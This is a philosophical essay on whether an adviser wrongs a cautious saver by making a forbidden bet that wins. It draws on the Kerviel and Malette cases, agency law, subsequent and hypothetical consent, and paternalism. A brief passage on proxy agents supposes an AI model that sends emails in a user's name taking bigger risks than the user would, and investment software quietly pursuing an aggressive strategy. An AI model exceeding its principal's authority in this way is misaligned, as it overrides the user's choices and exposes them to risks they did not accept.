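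At that point, the bank was in much the same position as the saver. The gamble was over and had paid off, and the bank didn't know about it. The investigators found that Kerviel had hidden the winnings with 115 pairs of fake transactions, which created false losses to offset his real gains.

Then, between January 2 and January 18, 2008, he built up a €49 billion bet on rising prices. The bank discovered the bet on January 20 and closed it over the next three days, losing €6.4 billion. The 2007 profit reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion.

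In Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016), the bank maintains that it did not permit these practices "regardless of the outcome." It said this after losing billions, and it had an interest in showing that it had never encouraged him. But some evidence for its claim predates the losses. In 2005, Kerviel's manager reprimanded him for a position of around €10 million in the insurer Allianz. His later efforts to conceal his profit also suggest that he didn't believe the bank wished him to trade this way. If he didn't, he lacked authority under the American Law Institute's definition.

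The limits were less clear for smaller trades. The investigators found that Kerviel's manager had tolerated speculative positions that Kerviel opened and closed within a day, although they had nothing to do with his job. If a principal repeatedly lets something pass, an agent can reasonably conclude that it is allowed. Kerviel might have used this argument to defend the small trades, but not a hidden position of €30 billion.

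Kerviel's case doesn't prove that lack of authority alone wronged the bank. He also forged emails, and deceiving an employer is wrong even without gambling. His bets were so large that they could have destroyed the bank, a danger the saver did not face. But the case does show that an employer can have a serious complaint against someone who has just made it almost €1.5 billion.

The legal remedies depended more on the financial result. In 2014, France's highest court upheld Kerviel's conviction for forgery, breach of trust and fraudulently entering data. But it overturned the award of damages and sent that question to another court to consider how far the bank shared responsibility. The bank sought €4.9 billion, its loss after subtracting the 2007 profit. It didn't ask for compensation for the unauthorized trades that made money, and the profit from them reduced its claim.

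In June 2016, the Paris Labour Court, which has lay judges, ordered the bank to pay Kerviel around €450,000. This included a bonus for 2007, which the court justified partly by saying that he had earned the bank more than €1.5 billion. The bank called this surprising and said it would appeal. Its objection was fair, because Kerviel had asked for his bonus on the basis of official profits of €55 million and had never told his managers about the rest. If unauthorized profits count toward an agent's pay, the agent has a good reason to gamble with the principal's money.

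### The transfusion that may have saved a life

On June 30, 1979, Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a car crash that killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse that said she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood transfusions under any circumstances. Her condition worsened, and Dr. David Shulman gave her blood although he knew about the card. Her daughter arrived about three hours after the transfusions began and objected, but Shulman refused to stop them. Malette recovered very well and sued him.

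The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and carefully, and that the treatment "may well have been responsible for saving her life." But he still held Shulman liable for battery, which covers intentionally touching someone in a harmful or offensive way without their consent, and awarded Malette $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Justice Robins, writing for the court, said that a doctor's authority is "necessarily a limited authority." A doctor who knows that a patient has refused a treatment can't override that refusal, even if most people would think the patient foolish.

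Shulman also argued that the battery was only technical, so the damages should be nominal. Robins thought this argument had some force but left the award alone, because the trial judge had found that Malette suffered mentally and emotionally. The $20,000 therefore compensated her for that suffering, not for a risk to her life, an injury to her body or the disregard of her card alone. If she had felt no distress, Shulman would still have committed a battery, but the award would probably have been small.

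The case supports the authority view, but it isn't quite a case of a risk that turned out well. Malette objected to receiving blood, and she received it. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that accepting blood forfeits the chance of resurrection and eternal life, so by her own beliefs it was far from clear that the doctor had left her better off. The saver, by contrast, may have refused only to avoid losses that never occurred. Robins says more generally that a doctor who operates without giving the patient the necessary information is liable even if the operation succeeds and benefits the patient. That rule also covers patients who have no religious objection and might be delighted with the result.

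The two cases also differ because the doctor treated Malette's body, while the adviser only bet the saver's money. The court called the right to decide what happens to one's own body fundamental. But the reasoning about limited authority doesn't depend entirely on that right. The trial judge compared the card to a written restriction on Malette's contract with her doctor, and the saver's instruction restricted the adviser's job in much the same way. If the saver sued over the winning bet, they might prove a breach but would struggle to show a loss. At most, they could point to distress at learning what the adviser had done.

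### How the role sets the limits

Principals rarely list everything an agent may do, so much of an agent's authority comes from their role. A client who hires a fund manager doesn't expect a call about every trade. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that financial advisers usually offer packages of investments that experts control, rather than letting clients decide on each investment. By choosing a package, the client gives the expert discretion over the investments in it.

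Clatterbuck and her co-authors also rely on a difference in role when they distinguish proxy agents, which are representatives, from off-the-shelf tools. A tool is anything people use to bring about a result they want. A representative also communicates the client's views and interests, and others treat what the representative does as though the client had done it. They count attorneys and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. Representatives have a special duty to act as the client would. An AI assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in a user's name would represent the user badly if it took much bigger risks than they would.

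Users of a tool can expect to know what they are getting. Clatterbuck and colleagues show how developers could tell them by reproducing the broker Charles Schwab's figures for three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. The conservative portfolio, with 30 percent in stocks, returned 8.1 percent a year with a maximum loss of 14 percent, while the aggressive one, with 80 percent in stocks, returned 10 percent a year with a maximum loss of 44.4 percent.

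A cautious person who knowingly picks the aggressive portfolio has authorized its risks, and can't complain that it doesn't suit their temperament. But if a developer sells investment software as conservative and it quietly follows the aggressive strategy, users can complain even after a good year. Their complaint would presumably be against the developer, since accountability requires being able to understand and answer for one's actions, and Clatterbuck and her co-authors doubted in 2024 that AI systems would soon be able to do this.

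This gives the distinction between representatives and tools a slightly different meaning from the one it has for deference. Both can exceed their authority, but we find the limits of a representative's authority by looking at what the client would do, and the limits of a tool's by looking at what the developer told the user. Shulman was a doctor and so not a representative in this sense, but he still had no right to ignore the card.

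Agents don't have to go along with limits they think are foolish. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that an adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help. Under American agency law, agents can also end their authority by telling the principal they renounce it. An adviser who found the saver absurdly cautious could have argued with them or resigned without risking their money.

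### Vague mandates and silent principals

The authority view is clearest when the principal has said what the agent may not do. It is less clear when the saver has said only, "Invest this sensibly." Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, an agent who knows what the principal means by an unclear instruction should go by that meaning. Otherwise, the agent should read the words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the agent's duties to the principal.

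This rules out the bet when the adviser knew the saver was cautious, because the adviser then knew roughly what the saver would mean by "sensibly." It probably also rules out the bet when the adviser doesn't know the saver's attitude to risk, because few people would understand a request to invest retirement savings as permission to take a one-in-ten chance of losing most of them.

The answer could change with a smaller bet. Suppose the adviser stakes only $50,000 on the same terms and leaves the rest in the safe plan. The saver will probably end up $10,000 better off than if all the money had stayed there, and at worst $50,000 worse off. An adviser might reasonably think that an ordinary instruction to invest allowed this. If so, the adviser had authority, and a saver who would have refused cannot complain that the adviser exceeded it, whether the bet wins or loses. That seems acceptable,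 because people who give vague instructions have to allow for some reasonable misunderstandings, and the saver could have been more specific.

The case is harder when the principal has said nothing. Robins said that Shulman could have given the transfusion if there had been no card, because doctors may treat unconscious patients in an emergency when they have no reason to believe that the patient would refuse. He thought necessity explained this permission better than implied consent did. Either way, the permission covers only urgent treatment. Section 681 of the German code similarly requires uninvited helpers to tell the principal what they are doing as soon as they can and, unless delay would be dangerous, to wait for a decision. The adviser faced no emergency and could have telephoned the saver.

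In the case of known caution, defenders of the authority view have to decide what limits an agent's authority. If only the principal's words limit it, a saver who never mentioned risk has no complaint, however obvious their caution was. If the agent's knowledge of the principal's wishes also limits it, as in American agency law, the saver has a complaint, but for almost the same reason as under deference. The second view is more plausible, since people shouldn't have to forbid what their adviser already knows they would hate.

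Sometimes the agent knows nothing about the principal's wishes and can't ask. Suppose a court appoints someone to manage the savings of a client in a coma, with no instructions except to look after the money. The manager has authority to invest it, but can't use the view to decide whether to invest cautiously or boldly, because the client has never decided that question and can't decide it now. The manager needs some other standard, such as Buchak's rule of assuming that a stranger is as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

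## The view that the principal's later or likely approval removes the wrong

An adviser who had no authority to make the bet might still hope to receive it afterward. Suppose the adviser confesses, and the saver looks at the balance and says, "I'm glad you did it." The remark could mean several things, most of which are compatible with the adviser having wronged the saver. Many people would feel that it settles the matter, though, because the money was the saver's and the saver isn't objecting.

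### Glad, forgiving or consenting

The saver may be glad only about the result. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river. Neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad that the bag is in the river and still want the prankster to pay for it.

The saver may be forgiving the adviser, but people forgive only what they think was a wrong. Or the saver may be *waiving* a complaint, which means deciding not to demand an apology, report the adviser or sue. People waive complaints for reasons such as hating quarrels or being unable to afford a lawyer. Waiving a complaint therefore doesn't show that there was no wrong, just as cancelling a debt doesn't show that the borrower never owed it.

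Consent gives permission, so if the saver had agreed to the bet beforehand, the adviser would not have disobeyed an instruction or overridden a refusal, and there would be nothing to forgive or waive. Believers in *subsequent consent*, or approval given after the act, think it can have the same effect.

### From Dworkin's wager to Carter's condition

The idea comes from writing about paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) describes parents who restrict their children as betting that the children will later see that the restrictions were wise. Dworkin calls this "future-oriented consent" and presents it as a limit on what parents may do. For adults, he instead asks which restrictions fully rational people would agree to in advance, as insurance against their own lapses.

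Rosemary Carter's *A justification of paternalism* (1974) made consent before or after an interference the key to justifying it for anyone. Her *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) made actual consent the basis of a condition that she considered both necessary and sufficient. According to the central part, quoted in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), the person must explicitly consent beforehand or, failing that, must afterward either explicitly consent or be disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

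John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows the appeal of this view. Someone is about to cross, and there is no time to warn them. If a passerby pulls them back and they say, "Thank you, I had no idea," the passerby can point to their agreement instead of claiming to know what is good for them. Unlike Carter's paternalists, the adviser didn't coerce anyone, but could appeal to the saver's remark in the same way.

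Van De Veer replied that people keep a right until they give it up. According to Chwang, Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could give up an earlier right. The saver still had their rights over the money while the bet was open, and nothing they say in December seems to change whether the adviser breached those rights in March.

### Chwang's defense

Chwang argues that each objection to subsequent consent would also count against prior consent. Nobody wants to give up prior consent, so the objections must fail.

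Chwang takes consent to be *not minding*, which for him includes giving up any claim to compensation. This differs from gratitude and from wanting, since someone who agrees to eat at a friend's favorite restaurant may still want to go elsewhere. In an example from his own life, a graduate student cited a draft of his article in a dissertation and then asked permission. Chwang had no desire for the citation, but he didn't mind it, and he said so. There is nothing mysterious about having this attitude after the event.

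That is true, but it matters when Chwang says he doesn't mind. If he says so beforehand, he never acquires a claim against the student, whereas saying so afterward may only waive a claim he already has. His example is persuasive partly because little was at stake and the student could expect a yes. If Chwang had refused and the student had cited the draft anyway, a later "I don't mind" would sound much more like letting the student off.

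Angela Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, makes a similar point with a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose. The patient clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does some anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves his new nose. He says he would have consented if he had known how it would look, and he won't press charges. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him. In a second version, the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. On Chwang's view, the surgeon then turns out not to have acted wrongly, which Sun finds implausible.

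The patient is in much the same position as the saver after the forbidden bet. However, Sun limits her argument to serious interventions on people's bodies, and she thinks different norms may govern property. One of her main arguments is that consent protects bodily integrity, which isn't at stake in a retirement account. But the nose example doesn't seem to depend on bodily integrity. Suppose a homeowner hires a painter for the kitchen and says not to touch the hall. The painter also paints the hall yellow, and the owner loves it. The painter still owes the owner an apology, though a smaller one than the surgeon owes the patient.

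### Waiting for the principal to speak

Later consent also depends on chance. In a later book that Chwang quotes, Van De Veer points out that someone who acts in the hope of later consent may never get it, because the other person might die first. On this view, whether the adviser has wronged the saver could depend on whether lightning kills the saver before they hear about the bet.

Chwang answers that we can judge an act by the facts or by the evidence. If we judge by the facts, relying on prior consent also depends on luck, since a malicious meddler could convince a surgeon that a patient had agreed when she had refused. If we judge by the evidence, relying on either prior or later consent doesn't depend on luck in this way, because all that matters is a reasonable expectation of consent.

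Neither way of judging helps the adviser much. Suppose we go by the evidence, and the saver would approve of the bet only if it won. The chance of approval on the day of the bet was then 90 percent, the same as the chance of winning. If that was high enough to give the adviser permission, it did so whether the bet won or lost. A furious saver left with $100,000, who never approves of the bet, would have no more grounds for complaint than a delighted one with $700,000. Chwang accepts that, on this way of judging, consent strictly conveys no power, and only the expectation of it does.

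If the bet's permissibility depends on whether the principal in fact approves later, nobody can tell whether it is permissible while it is open. A colleague who notices it in March can't tell whether there is a wrong to stop. Chwang compares later consent to a bank loan, which people can get now because they will repay it later. But a borrower's default doesn't show that they never had permission to take the money. The surgeon's case is also different, because the patient had already refused, and the surgeon could have found this out by asking her. The adviser could also have asked the saver, who would have said no.

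The saver may also change their mind more than once. They might approve in June, disapprove in October after a neighbor loses everything on a similar bet, and approve again at Christmas. Tziporah Kasachkoff raised this problem for subsequent consent. Chwang replies that people also waver before an act, and that their latest opinion isn't always the one to follow, since they might refuse while sober and agree while drunk. He is right about both, but before the act, an agent has to deal only with the opinions the principal has formed so far. If later opinions count, the verdict on whether the bet wronged the saver could keep changing for the rest of their life.

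### Refusals that the principal will later regret

Critics also object that later consent would excuse a man who has sex with women against their will, if he can predict that they will accept it afterward. Chwang is willing to grant that this is still rape. He thinks sex is special because a refusal at the time typically outweighs consent given before or after. He thinks refusals have less protection in ordinary transactions, such as the sale of a collection of Beatles albums.

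Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent*, thinks present refusals have priority much more widely. Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear but loses his nerve on the day. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and then regains it, and that he will later say the piercing would have been fine, but it would still be wrong to pierce his ear. Bethany lets someone take a shortcut across her lawn, then withdraws permission because she wrongly suspects them of taking her garden gnome. They still have to keep off the lawn, even though they can prove who the real thief is and so know she will eventually say that crossing would have been fine.

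Dougherty argues that a rule of respecting people's refusals at the time they make them, except where there is a binding contract, best serves their interests. Such a rule can serve people best in general even if breaking it would do no harm in a particular case.

Bethany's case is relevant to the saver's because both involve property. If her later approval can't permit a walk across her lawn, it is hard to see how the saver's later approval could permit a bet the saver had forbidden. Subsequent consent is more plausible when the saver was known to be cautious but never explicitly refused the bet. Even then, its defenders need to explain why the saver is giving permission and not merely dropping a complaint.

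### Approval that the bet produced

Nobody can justify an act by brainwashing the victim into approving of it. In her thesis, Carter excludes consent gained by "warping" a person's preferences or due to missing information or a logical error. Chwang excludes consent produced by bypassing a person's reasoning. He notes that ordinary parents also instill the values by which their children later approve of their upbringing, and he doesn't say exactly which kinds of influence invalidate consent.

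The bet itself produced the saver's approval, even though the adviser didn't brainwash anyone. If the bet had lost, the saver would have disapproved. They might also infer from the win that the bet had been safe, which is the kind of mistake Carter had in mind. Or having $700,000 might make them feel able to take risks they would have refused with $500,000, and see their old caution as timid.

Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, separates approval that depends on new information from approval that depends on new values. His character Gauguin the Gambler puts his family's life savings on a single number at roulette and wins. Looking back, he feels sick about the risk but is glad he took it. Salow agrees that this gladness doesn't make guilt or blame inappropriate.

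Salow contrasts the gambler with a couple who must choose between two boys to adopt. One boy will have a miserable life if they don't take him, while the other will manage reasonably well. They take the second boy because he has a cute smile. This is the wrong choice, and Salow doesn't think their later love for the boy makes it right. But once they love him as their son, they can endorse the choice even if they consider only what they knew at the time. Salow argues that they shouldn't feel remorse and, more tentatively, that other people shouldn't blame them.

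Salow writes about people looking back on their own choices, but the same distinction applies to the saver's approval. A saver who is glad only because the bet won is in the gambler's position, and might well feel sick thinking about the risk. If the win has made the saver bolder, they could sincerely endorse the bet on the odds the adviser faced. But this endorsement comes from an attitude to risk that the saver didn't have when the adviser was supposed to be acting for them.

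Later disapproval has similar limits. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers someone who is stopped from crossing the unsafe bridge and later condemns the interference. The condemnation makes it wrong to interfere again, but it doesn't make the original interference wrong if nobody knew then that the person would object. The saver's remark could likewise change what the adviser may do in future. If it means "do it again," the adviser has authority for the next bet, though it would be wise to check.

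### What consent is for

How much later approval matters depends partly on why people's consent matters. Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, contrasts several answers. Mill thought people are the best judges of their own interests. If so, later consent should often count for more than earlier consent, just as people can judge a movie better after seeing it. But if consent matters because it gives people control over what happens to them, later consent comes too late, since nobody can control the past. Someone who accepts Mill's answer would therefore take the saver's approval seriously, but for much the same reason the simple view gives, that the bet served the saver's interests.

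Witmer-Rich reports that criminal law rejects later consent as a defense. He discusses an apparent exception, the 1908 Georgia case *Holsey v. State*. A man rode someone else's mule without permission, and the owner gave him a choice between a whipping and paying for the animal. He paid, but the state prosecuted him. The court overturned his conviction because the owner had acquiesced, but limited its ruling to private wrongs involving property.

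The mule's owner demanded payment for the ride, which suggests that he thought the rider had wronged him, not that he approved of the ride. He had settled a complaint, and the court saw no reason for the state to reopen it.

### Ratification

The law of agency allows principals to authorize an act after it has been done. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement of Agency, a principal *ratifies* an act done on their behalf by affirming it, and the act then has the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. Principals can ratify in words, or by conduct that justifies others in assuming that they consent, such as knowingly keeping the benefits.

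Ratification is especially important in dealings with third parties. Suppose the adviser placed the bet with a dealer, who could refuse to pay because the adviser had no authority. By ratifying the bet, the saver may be able to hold the dealer to it. But the saver can't claim the winnings and refuse to pay the dealer's fee, because section 4.07 doesn't let a principal ratify only part of a single transaction.

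Principals also can't always wait to see how things turn out before ratifying. Under section 4.05, a principal can no longer ratify once the dealer has withdrawn, or once circumstances have changed so much that holding the dealer to the bargain would be unfair. Otherwise, a principal could ratify only the bets that won, at the dealer's expense. A dealer might make this objection to a saver who ratifies a bet after it has won.

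A saver who ratifies what the adviser did normally can't go on to claim that the adviser acted without authority, because section 4.02 treats the act as if it had been authorized from the start. But ratification doesn't protect an agent who obtained it by misrepresentation, or one whose principal ratified only to avoid a loss. If the adviser had signed a contract to buy an apartment in the saver's name, the saver might go through with the purchase because backing out would cost even more, and could still hold the adviser responsible.

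The principal must also know what they are approving. Under section 4.06, a ratification doesn't bind a principal who lacked material facts without realizing it. If the adviser reports only that the savings had a good year, the saver's "I'm glad" ratifies very little, because the saver doesn't know how much the adviser staked or at what odds.

When a saver who knows everything ratifies the act, it has effect only *as if* the agent had authority. That phrase would be pointless if the agent had really had authority all along, so ratification differs from the retroactive permission that Chwang defends, though the two may look alike. Similarly, a pay raise that an employer backdates to January entitles the staff to more money for January, but it doesn't mean that the employer broke their contracts that month.

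Ratification therefore resembles a waiver at least as much as it resembles consent. A saver who has knowingly adopted the bet has given up their legal claim. It would be odd for them to keep demanding an apology, but they could still reasonably change advisers.

### What the saver would have said

An adviser who can't rely on what the saver said might appeal to *hypothetical consent*, which is approval that a person would have given if asked. Carter's condition already allows for this, since it covers people who are merely disposed to consent.

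Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two common objections to relying on hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power, and powers have no effect unless people use them, just as water you would have had under other conditions doesn't quench your thirst. The second is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. If a transfusion is permissible because an unconscious patient would have agreed to it, and she would have agreed because she wants to live, then it is permissible because she wants to live.

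Enoch accepts most of this second argument but not its conclusion. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and several structures might make it soluble. To explain some biological fact, we may need to know only that the substance is soluble, not which structure it has. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed.

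Enoch compares two unconscious patients to show when hypothetical consent matters. Both would have refused a transfusion, one because of her beliefs as a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, but he finds treating the Christian Scientist more troubling. Her objection is part of how she thinks of herself, while the other patient may see his fear as something to overcome. Enoch says this difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist were happy about the transfusion afterward. Acting against people's deep commitments alienates them from their own lives, and hypothetical consent matters when it shows that an act avoids that alienation.

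People also care about *sovereignty*, or having the last say over certain matters. Enoch imagines that his daughter, who worries about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments is about salt, but it is his body and his life. If he insists on having the salt, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes answer the concern about alienation, but never the concern about sovereignty.

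This does little to help the adviser, because the saver would have refused. In the forbidden bet the saver did refuse, and they have at least as good a claim to the final say over their savings as Enoch has over his salt. In the other two versions, the adviser could have telephoned, and the saver would have said no.

To claim that the saver would have agreed, the adviser has to change what the saver knew. The saver might have agreed to the bet if they had known it would win, but so would almost anyone, and they would have been agreeing to a certain $700,000 rather than a gamble. Sun's patient said he would have consented if he had known how his nose would look, and his remark has the same weakness.

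The adviser might instead argue that the saver would have agreed if they had been less cautious. On Enoch's account, the strength of this appeal depends on how deep their caution goes. If they consider it good sense and have built their life around it, the appeal fails completely. If they see it as a nervous habit, like the fear of needles, and wish they could lose it, the bet does less to alienate them from their own life. But Enoch isn't sure that doctors may treat even the patient who fears needles if he is awake and refusing, and the saver was awake throughout.

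The adviser might also say that the saver would have given in if pressed for long enough over lunch. Enoch discusses a similar case, in which an unconscious Christian Scientist would have weakened and accepted a blood transfusion if he had been awake. Enoch finds the case unclear, but suggests that it may lie between that of a patient who would have held firm and that of one with no religious objection. If so, agreement that the adviser could have got only by wearing the saver down would count for something, but less than wholehearted agreement.

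Even a client who would have said yes immediately may have a complaint. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. A client who loves risk might likewise resent not being asked about the bet.

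## The view that the principal's own good can justify overriding them

An adviser who can't claim that the saver agreed to the bet, or would have agreed, may instead give the *paternalist* defense that it was for the saver's own good. Soft paternalists interfere only with choices that aren't fully a person's own, because the person is misinformed, drunk or under pressure. The passerby at Mill's unsafe bridge is a soft paternalist. Hard paternalists also override choices that sober adults make with full knowledge of the facts.

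A well-meaning adviser is paternalist in the forbidden bet and in the case of known caution. An adviser who made the bet to earn a commission was merely selfish, and one who didn't know the saver's attitude to risk was careless rather than paternalist, because they didn't know there was a will to override. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, adds that imposing a choice on people is paternalist only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make. A bank that refuses to lend the saver money for a sports car may be patronizing, but it doesn't meet this condition, because the money is the bank's. The adviser's bet does meet it, because the retirement savings were the saver's.

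Even so, this is an unusual sort of paternalism. Paternalists mostly stop people from taking risks, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, whereas the adviser exposed a cautious person to a risk for the sake of a gain.

### Weighing a person's good against their will

A person's good still seems to matter after they have said no. Suppose a hiker decides to leave a safety rope behind because it is an ugly color, and a friend secretly packs it anyway. The rope could save the hiker's life, and carrying it would hardly burden the hiker.

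Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, traces how Joel Feinberg, one of paternalism's most forceful critics, changed his mind about paternalist reasons, which appeal to a person's own good to justify overriding them. Feinberg distinguished several views of how people's autonomy relates to their good. Some think that letting people run their own lives always serves their good, so the two never conflict. Others think they can conflict, and either always put the good first, always put autonomy first, or weigh one against the other. In 1986 Feinberg always put autonomy first and called it a trump card. Two years later he conceded that giving paternalist reasons no weight at all was too extreme, though he still thought they would rarely, if ever, win. He compared them to mice, which weigh less than people, although a very fat mouse could weigh more than a tiny premature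 baby.

Once critics allow a person's good to be weighed against their choice at all, hard paternalists need only find cases where the good outweighs the choice. Pope argues that seven conditions are necessary, and together sufficient, to justify interfering. The interference must aim to protect the person from significant harm, be very likely to succeed, and prevent more harm than it causes. The person's stake in the choice must be either small or irrational. No morally better and less restrictive method can be available, the interference must go no further than it needs to, and there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions are met.

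The saver's bet falls well short of Pope's conditions. Its 90 percent chance of success may be high enough, but it didn't protect the saver from any harm, since the safe plan would have paid $600,000. The saver had a large stake in how they would retire, and the adviser could have called them to argue for the bet. Winning doesn't change this, because the conditions concern what the evidence supported when the adviser acted.

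Paternalists would have a stronger case with another client, who has 20 years until retirement and insists on keeping $500,000 in an account that pays no interest. If prices rise by 10 percent a year, the money will by then buy what about $74,000 buys now. The client understands this but finds investing distasteful. After months of argument, the adviser quietly moves the money into government bonds that keep pace with prices. Many people would hesitate to condemn the adviser, and a defender of Pope's view could say that the client's interest in keeping cash was irrational.

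Whether the adviser has wronged this client is a further question. Pope describes two ways to model the limits of autonomy. In the first, autonomy doesn't protect choices once the danger passes some threshold, so the client had no right that the adviser could infringe. In the second, autonomy protects every choice, but the need to prevent harm can outweigh that protection. The adviser then infringed the client's right for a sufficient reason, and may owe the client an explanation and perhaps an apology, much as Thomson's rescuers owe something to the owner of the drug. Feinberg thought the two models expressed the same reasoning in different metaphors. That may be true for a legislator deciding what to permit, but it matters to the client whether the adviser infringed a right.

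### What critics object to

One standard objection on Pope's list is that people are the best judges of their own good, but this is only partly true of the saver. A good decision needed both the adviser's better knowledge of the odds and the saver's better knowledge of what retiring on $100,000 would be like for them.

Other critics object that paternalists substitute their own judgment on a question that was someone else's to answer, which they think is wrong even if the paternalist judges better. A friend who understands careers better than you do still shouldn't secretly turn down a job offer in your name.

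Another account focuses on the principal's will. A saver who says no to a bet means to settle the question, not to give the adviser one more fact to weigh alongside interest rates. An adviser who counts the refusal as one of the bet's disadvantages has already failed to respect it, even if the adviser then keeps to the safe plan. This seems right about retirement savings, but it is harder to accept about the hiker's rope, where someone might die because a refusal over color was treated as final.

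People also resent paternalism because it implies that they can't manage their own affairs. The bet conveyed no such message while it was secret, so this can't be the whole complaint. But when the adviser confesses, the saver learns how little their refusal counted. The win may make this more galling, because the adviser can also claim to have been proved right.

The remaining objections on Pope's list are about what happens if paternalism becomes common. People learn to choose well by choosing, they may lose some individuality if others keep correcting them, and small interferences may lead to larger ones. These are good reasons against a general practice, but the saver has little to complain about on these grounds, because one secret bet did little to hinder their development.

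### Caution that is mistaken or unreasonable

Most people who would override the saver's caution would want to find something wrong with it first. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) defends respecting people's attitudes to risk, but notes that the case for doing so is much weaker when their preferences rest on false beliefs, irrationality, or far less evidence than others have.

Suppose the saver refused the bet because they thought it had an even chance of losing. At those odds it would be worth only $400,000 on average, so anyone sensible would refuse. The adviser can correct this mistake by telling the saver the real odds. If the saver then agrees, the adviser has permission and doesn't need a paternalistic justification. If the saver still refuses, the mistake wasn't the reason. An adviser who bets without this conversation is only guessing that the saver's caution comes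 from a mistake. The passerby at the bridge has to guess because there is no time to talk.

One could instead argue that the saver's caution is unreasonable in itself, but it seems reasonable by Buchak's standard. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains that Buchak separates attitudes that are rational, meaning coherent, from those that are also reasonable. Preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger may be coherent, but it isn't reasonable. A saver with r(p) = p² gives the worse half of the possible results three times as much weight as the better half, well within the limit of about five times that Buchak tentatively sets for reasonable attitudes.

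If r(p) = p^2.5 marks the limit of reasonable caution, the most cautious reasonable saver would accept the bet once the chance of losing fell below about 7 percent. By this standard, a client who refused at 1 percent would be unreasonable. But the standard rests on a rough estimate, and an adviser who relied on it would be risking someone's retirement.

The adviser is also a poor choice to apply this standard. People tend to think their own willingness to take risks is about right, so bold advisers will find many of their clients irrational. Cibinel assumes that, apart from extremes, no attitude to risk serves a person's interests better than the others. If so, the adviser can say that the saver is better off with $700,000 than with $600,000, but not that gambling was the better way to look after them. When relatives think someone can no longer manage their own money, they normally have to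 persuade a court, which can hear from the person concerned. It would be strange to let an adviser reach the same verdict alone, in secret, about a client whose instructions are meant to restrain the adviser.

### One bet or a hundred

An adviser might accept that the saver's caution is reasonable but think the saver applies it badly by judging each bet in isolation. Suppose the adviser splits the saver's bet into 100 small independent ones. Compared with the safe plan, each has a 90 percent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $5,000, for an average gain of $400. A saver with r(p) = p² values each bet on its own at −5,000 + 0.81 × 6,000, or −$140, and turns it down. If they turn down all 100 this way, they give up an average total gain of $40,000.

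If the saver takes all hundred bets as a package, the result falls behind the safe plan only if at least 17 of them lose, which has a probability of about 2 percent. The chance of ending $20,000 or more behind is about one in 500. With the same function, the package scores about $30,000 *above* the safe plan. So this saver should refuse any one of the bets on its own but accept all hundred together.

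Thoma says preferences like these are very common, and compares them with a case from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused a favorable bet on one coin toss but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. People who are offered small gambles one at a time and refuse each one may do worse than they need to, even by their own standards. An adviser would help them by pointing this out.

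It doesn't follow that the adviser was right to make the large bet. In the package, gains on some bets nearly always cover losses on others, whereas nothing covers the loss if the large bet fails. The average gain is $40,000 either way, but the large bet gave the saver a one-in-ten chance of being $500,000 behind, compared with a one-in-500 chance of being $20,000 behind with the package. The large bet wasn't part of a long series of similar bets, so the saver wasn't overlooking one.

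Repeating the large bet wouldn't have helped either. A saver who lost it early would have only $100,000 left and couldn't afford the next one, and in ten bets at these odds, the chance of losing at least once is about 65 percent. The package works because each stake is small compared with the savings, and it works only if the bets are independent. If all hundred depended on the same share price, they would win or lose together, and the saver would in effect be making the large bet.

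The comparison makes the adviser look worse. If a hundred independent bets were available, the adviser could have chosen a package of them that had the same average gain and suited the saver's attitude to risk, but instead chose a single bet that didn't suit it.

### A thousand clients

But suppose the adviser has 1,000 clients, each with $500,000 and as cautious as the saver, and makes an independent bet for each of them. About 900 end up $100,000 better off than under the safe plan, and about 100 end up $500,000 worse off. Together they gain about $40 million, and the chance that they end up worse off as a group is less than one in a billion.

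This is an impressive business record, but a paternalist justifies overriding people by *their own* good, and the 100 losers get none of the $40 million. Utilitarianism holds that we should bring about the greatest total or average welfare. In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens describes the familiar complaint that this requires us to help the better off at the expense of the worse off whenever the gain is even slightly larger than the loss. A client left with $100,000 could make the same complaint about appealing to the adviser's average.

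The adviser could cite the average to the clients who lost if the winnings had been pooled. Each client would then have received about $640,000, almost certainly between $620,000 and $660,000, and even a very cautious person could welcome that. But pooling would turn the bets back into the package of small bets, with each client holding a thousandth of every bet. Without pooling, no client receives $640,000, which is only the average across all the clients.

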